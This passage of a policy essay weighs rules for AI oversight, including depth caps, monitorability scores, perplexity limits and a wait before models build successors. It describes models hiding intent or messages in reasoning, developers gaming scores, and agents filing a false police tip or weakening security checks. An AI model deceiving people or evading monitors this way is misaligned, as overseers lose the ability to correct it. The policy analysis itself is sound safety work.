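- The developer can't add tokens there that have no such origin, apart from a few with a meaning people have assigned, such as a marker for the end of a text.
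- The developer can't turn the tokens into a code for some other kind of data.
- Training can't treat the tokens as adjustable numbers and tune them to suit the next layer. (Sheffield and colleagues think this probably follows from the other conditions, but they state it separately because it matters so much.)

Without the condition about codes, a developer could have a model convert its vectors into pages of ordinary words and then back. Every step would look like text, and the measured depth would be low, but a person reading the pages would learn nothing.

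An inspector would need to see the design, the training plan and the settings the developer uses to run the model. The weights alone wouldn't be enough, because the number of loops can be a setting. A rule would also have to specify whether to calculate depth from the maximum number of steps or the usual number. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* bases its higher depth figure on the maximum of 48 rounds of revision, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large. The maximum is safer, because no inspector can watch every run.

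Sheffield and colleagues also want companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on text from a deep one. The shallow model might pick up something it would not have learned by itself, such as a way to hide messages in its reasoning.

The cap would still miss a lot, because it doesn't cover any legibility lost through ordinary later training. If Pachocki's description of Astra's depth is right, Astra would have stayed within a cap set at twice GPT-4's depth, even though it was harder to monitor than Sol.

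A minimum monitorability score would deal with this, because it applies to the finished model, but a developer could game it more easily. OpenAI designed its tests to assess the monitor as well as the model, so a developer could raise the score by changing only the monitor. Suppose the minimum is 0.7 and the score is the share of cheats caught multiplied by the share of honest attempts cleared. If a monitor catches 75 of 100 cheats and clears 90 of 100 honest attempts, the model scores 0.675 and fails. If the developer switches to a monitor that catches 85 and still clears 90, the same model scores 0.765 and passes. The switch improves oversight only if the developer also uses the better monitor in practice.

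A rule's effect would also depend on how it defines monitorability. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it by all the evidence an overseer can examine, including the system's actions and outputs. A model could do well by that definition even as its written reasoning became less and less informative to a monitor.

A required score would also tempt the developer to train on the reasoning, although OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that this can make a model hide its intent. For example, the developer might reward a model for mentioning hints like the ones in the test. The model could then score high without mentioning other influences on its answers.

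To trust the score, an inspector would have to run tests the developer had never seen, always with the same monitor, and examine the raw reasoning and training records. The inspector could do this without making the reasoning public. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable. Confidential inspection would be compatible with that aim.

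The mildest rule would require developers to publish their scores. It wouldn't stop any release, but outsiders could see a decline, as they did when OpenAI published Astra's results. A developer could comply and still reveal little by publishing one average over many tests, or by leaving out models that only its own staff use. The rule would therefore have to name the tests, cover internal models and let an inspector compare the published figures with the raw results.

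A generous cap on depth, combined with a duty to publish scores, currently looks more workable than a minimum score. The cap would prevent a sudden jump in hidden reasoning, and publication would expose a gradual decline without setting a pass mark for developers to train towards. Developers would still have some reason to make their scores look better, because bad scores would bring bad publicity.

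### Who answers for what an agent did

Readable reasoning also matters after harm has occurred, when people have to decide who was responsible. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. The paper opens with incidents from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

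A false tip to the police shows why the reasoning matters. An agent might send it because it copied the wrong address or because a police search would get a rival out of the way. The police would receive the same message either way, and a log of actions might look the same too, but the developer would need to fix a copying error in the first case and a willingness to deceive the police in the second. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

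The law could avoid some of this difficulty by making developers pay for the harm their agents cause, whatever the reason. Victims would then get compensation without proving what an agent was trying to do, but investigators would still need to know the agent's reasons in order to prevent similar cases. Developers might also prefer reasoning that nobody can read if readable reasoning could be used against them in court. Requiring them to keep a readable record of the reasoning, or letting courts assume that a missing record would have counted against them, would reduce that incentive.

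The record can be misleading. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which found that people reviewing an agent's code tend to accept the agent's account of what it did. A court could likewise be too quick to accept a chain of thought if it treated it as a confession.

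### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki wants rules too, but he is less confident that written reasoning will stay useful. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, he says OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He attributes this to models' growing control over their reasoning, their ability to do more without it, and the way they now mix it with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. He hopes to combine readable reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal vectors, and he wants mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

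On 22 November Pachocki made a more specific proposal in an essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence". He wants developers to agree on limits to how capable their models can become, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is "a successor to CoT [chain-of-thought] monitors", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). So the proposal wouldn't require anyone to preserve readable reasoning.

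The limit would depend partly on log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower scores are better. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further large changes at around 0.68 to 0.7. (If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.69 means the model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.) He doesn't know what those changes will be, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he warned developers may not be testing for them.

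Pachocki concedes that reasoning in words makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Mint's *Explained* reports. This is a serious weakness in a limit based on perplexity alone. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and introduced reasoning models in between. Such a limit would hardly have registered that change.

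Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company has its own way of cutting text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total error of 200 when predicting the same 1,000-byte file. One cuts the file into 250 tokens, so its error is 0.8 per token. The other cuts it into 300, so its error is about 0.67. If models may not score below 0.75, only the second breaks the limit. A developer could therefore comply by using longer tokens. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.2 for both models. Microsoft, which published its own score of 0.819 in response to Pachocki, suggested a measure like this. Its score was directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

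An inspector would need to run the unfinished base model on text that the developer had kept out of training, and confirm that the text had been kept out. The milestone would be harder to judge. Do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026) reports that Pachocki has not named a first limit or a starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it. If developers decide for themselves, one could declare a weak tool for translating vectors to be the successor and carry on. An outside body could instead plant faults in a model and require the new monitor to find a set share of them.

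### What the law asks about undo

The European Union's AI Act already contains duties that resemble an undo, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override or reverse an output. If a developer has reason to think its system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires the developer to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

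If a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, Article 14 would let the employer change the decision, but the job may already have gone to someone else. A recall under Article 20 would do little about weights the developer had already published. Many agents that delete databases or send emails would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would apply to them.

California's SB 53 requires leading developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. Help Net Security reports that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers could not find who is responsible for that assessment in what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published. They found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is finished, but none that would withdraw it if the audit went badly. A company may well have someone who does this, but outsiders can't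 check that the person exists or has the authority to act.

If a rule only required developers to have an undo, they could comply with a written plan that nobody has tried. An inspector would learn more by testing the undo. She could time the company as it restores last month's model, and check that an agent's credentials don't give it access to the backups. To test whether real-world actions can be undone, she could make a test payment to an account she controls and see whether the company recovers the money or only changes its own records.

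### A wait before a model helps to build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a rule on 30 November that would make it easier to reverse a change to the AI itself. According to the news site Common Dreams, his outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. It also includes mandatory risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests backed by government power to block a model, and evaluators who work inside companies with much the same access as employees.

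The wait keeps reversal possible because, until it ends, the new model changes nothing that its successor will inherit. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, and on 20 April testers discover that it sometimes weakens security checks in the code it writes. With a 60-day wait, the developer can go back to the old model and lose only the new one. Without the wait, the new model would have had 50 days to write training software and data. At 500 changes a day, people would have 25,000 changes to check. They might also be unable to trust their own tests, since the Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that an agent's blind spots can gradually become part of the tests meant to catch them.

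A fault that takes 100 days to appear would still get through a 90-day wait, but only ten days of work would need checking. The wait also achieves little if nobody tests the model during it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed periods are "too fast" and would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

Developers could argue about when the wait begins. A company might call a new model a small update to one that had already waited, or let the new model write tests and say that writing tests was not development. An inspector would need a record of which model wrote each piece of code and training data.

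### Cost, rivals and antitrust law

A wait of 60 to 90 days would cost developers money. If a company builds a new model every six months and can't work usefully on the next one during the wait, each cycle would lengthen by a third to a half. In practice, people and older models could continue some of the work, and the company could sell the new model in the meantime if it was safe to release. Anthropic has already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so some delay is evidently feasible. A language constraint could also cost developers money. They might give up savings in computing, and Kahn notes that hiding part of a model's reasoning makes the model harder for competitors to copy by training on its output.

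A rule that applies to every company in a country removes much of the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His September essay proposed coordination among companies in democratic countries, then global agreements with inspections, which he considered the hardest step. Some checks would be possible without foreign cooperation. If a developer in any country publishes a model's design and weights, anyone can estimate the model's serial depth. Checking a model that a foreign company keeps on its own servers would require access to it.

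Companies that agreed on limits among themselves could break American antitrust law. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the Sherman Act forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those that only limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. A court could treat a promise to slow down AI development the same way, and then a safety justification probably wouldn't help. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The firm thinks a court would view a joint investment in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable.

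By that reasoning, Pachocki's common limits carry more legal risk than a shared set of monitorability tests, because the limits directly restrict what companies build. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection. Amodei acknowledged the problem and suggested government mediation or exemptions. A company can also invite outside evaluators without making an agreement with its competitors, as Anthropic has done. Legislation would avoid most of the difficulty, since companies obeying the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

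However, companies may not support the legislation they describe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

### Fixing a weak measure in law

Even a well-supported law could require the wrong thing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who helped develop the measure of serial depth, make this objection to Amodei's plan. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The AI Security Institute likewise says that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

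This is a strong objection to a permanent pass mark, but a weaker one to a duty to report, which would produce the evidence needed to choose a better measure. It is also weaker against a cap meant only to prevent an extreme change, because such a cap can be useful without being precise. A legislature could write the aim into law and let an agency revise the tests each year, although companies would then lobby the agency.

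A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passed comprehensive regulations. The ban wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to read a model's reasoning or reverse its actions, but an inspector would still have to decide whether a particular model surpassed human abilities, preferably before its developer finished training it.
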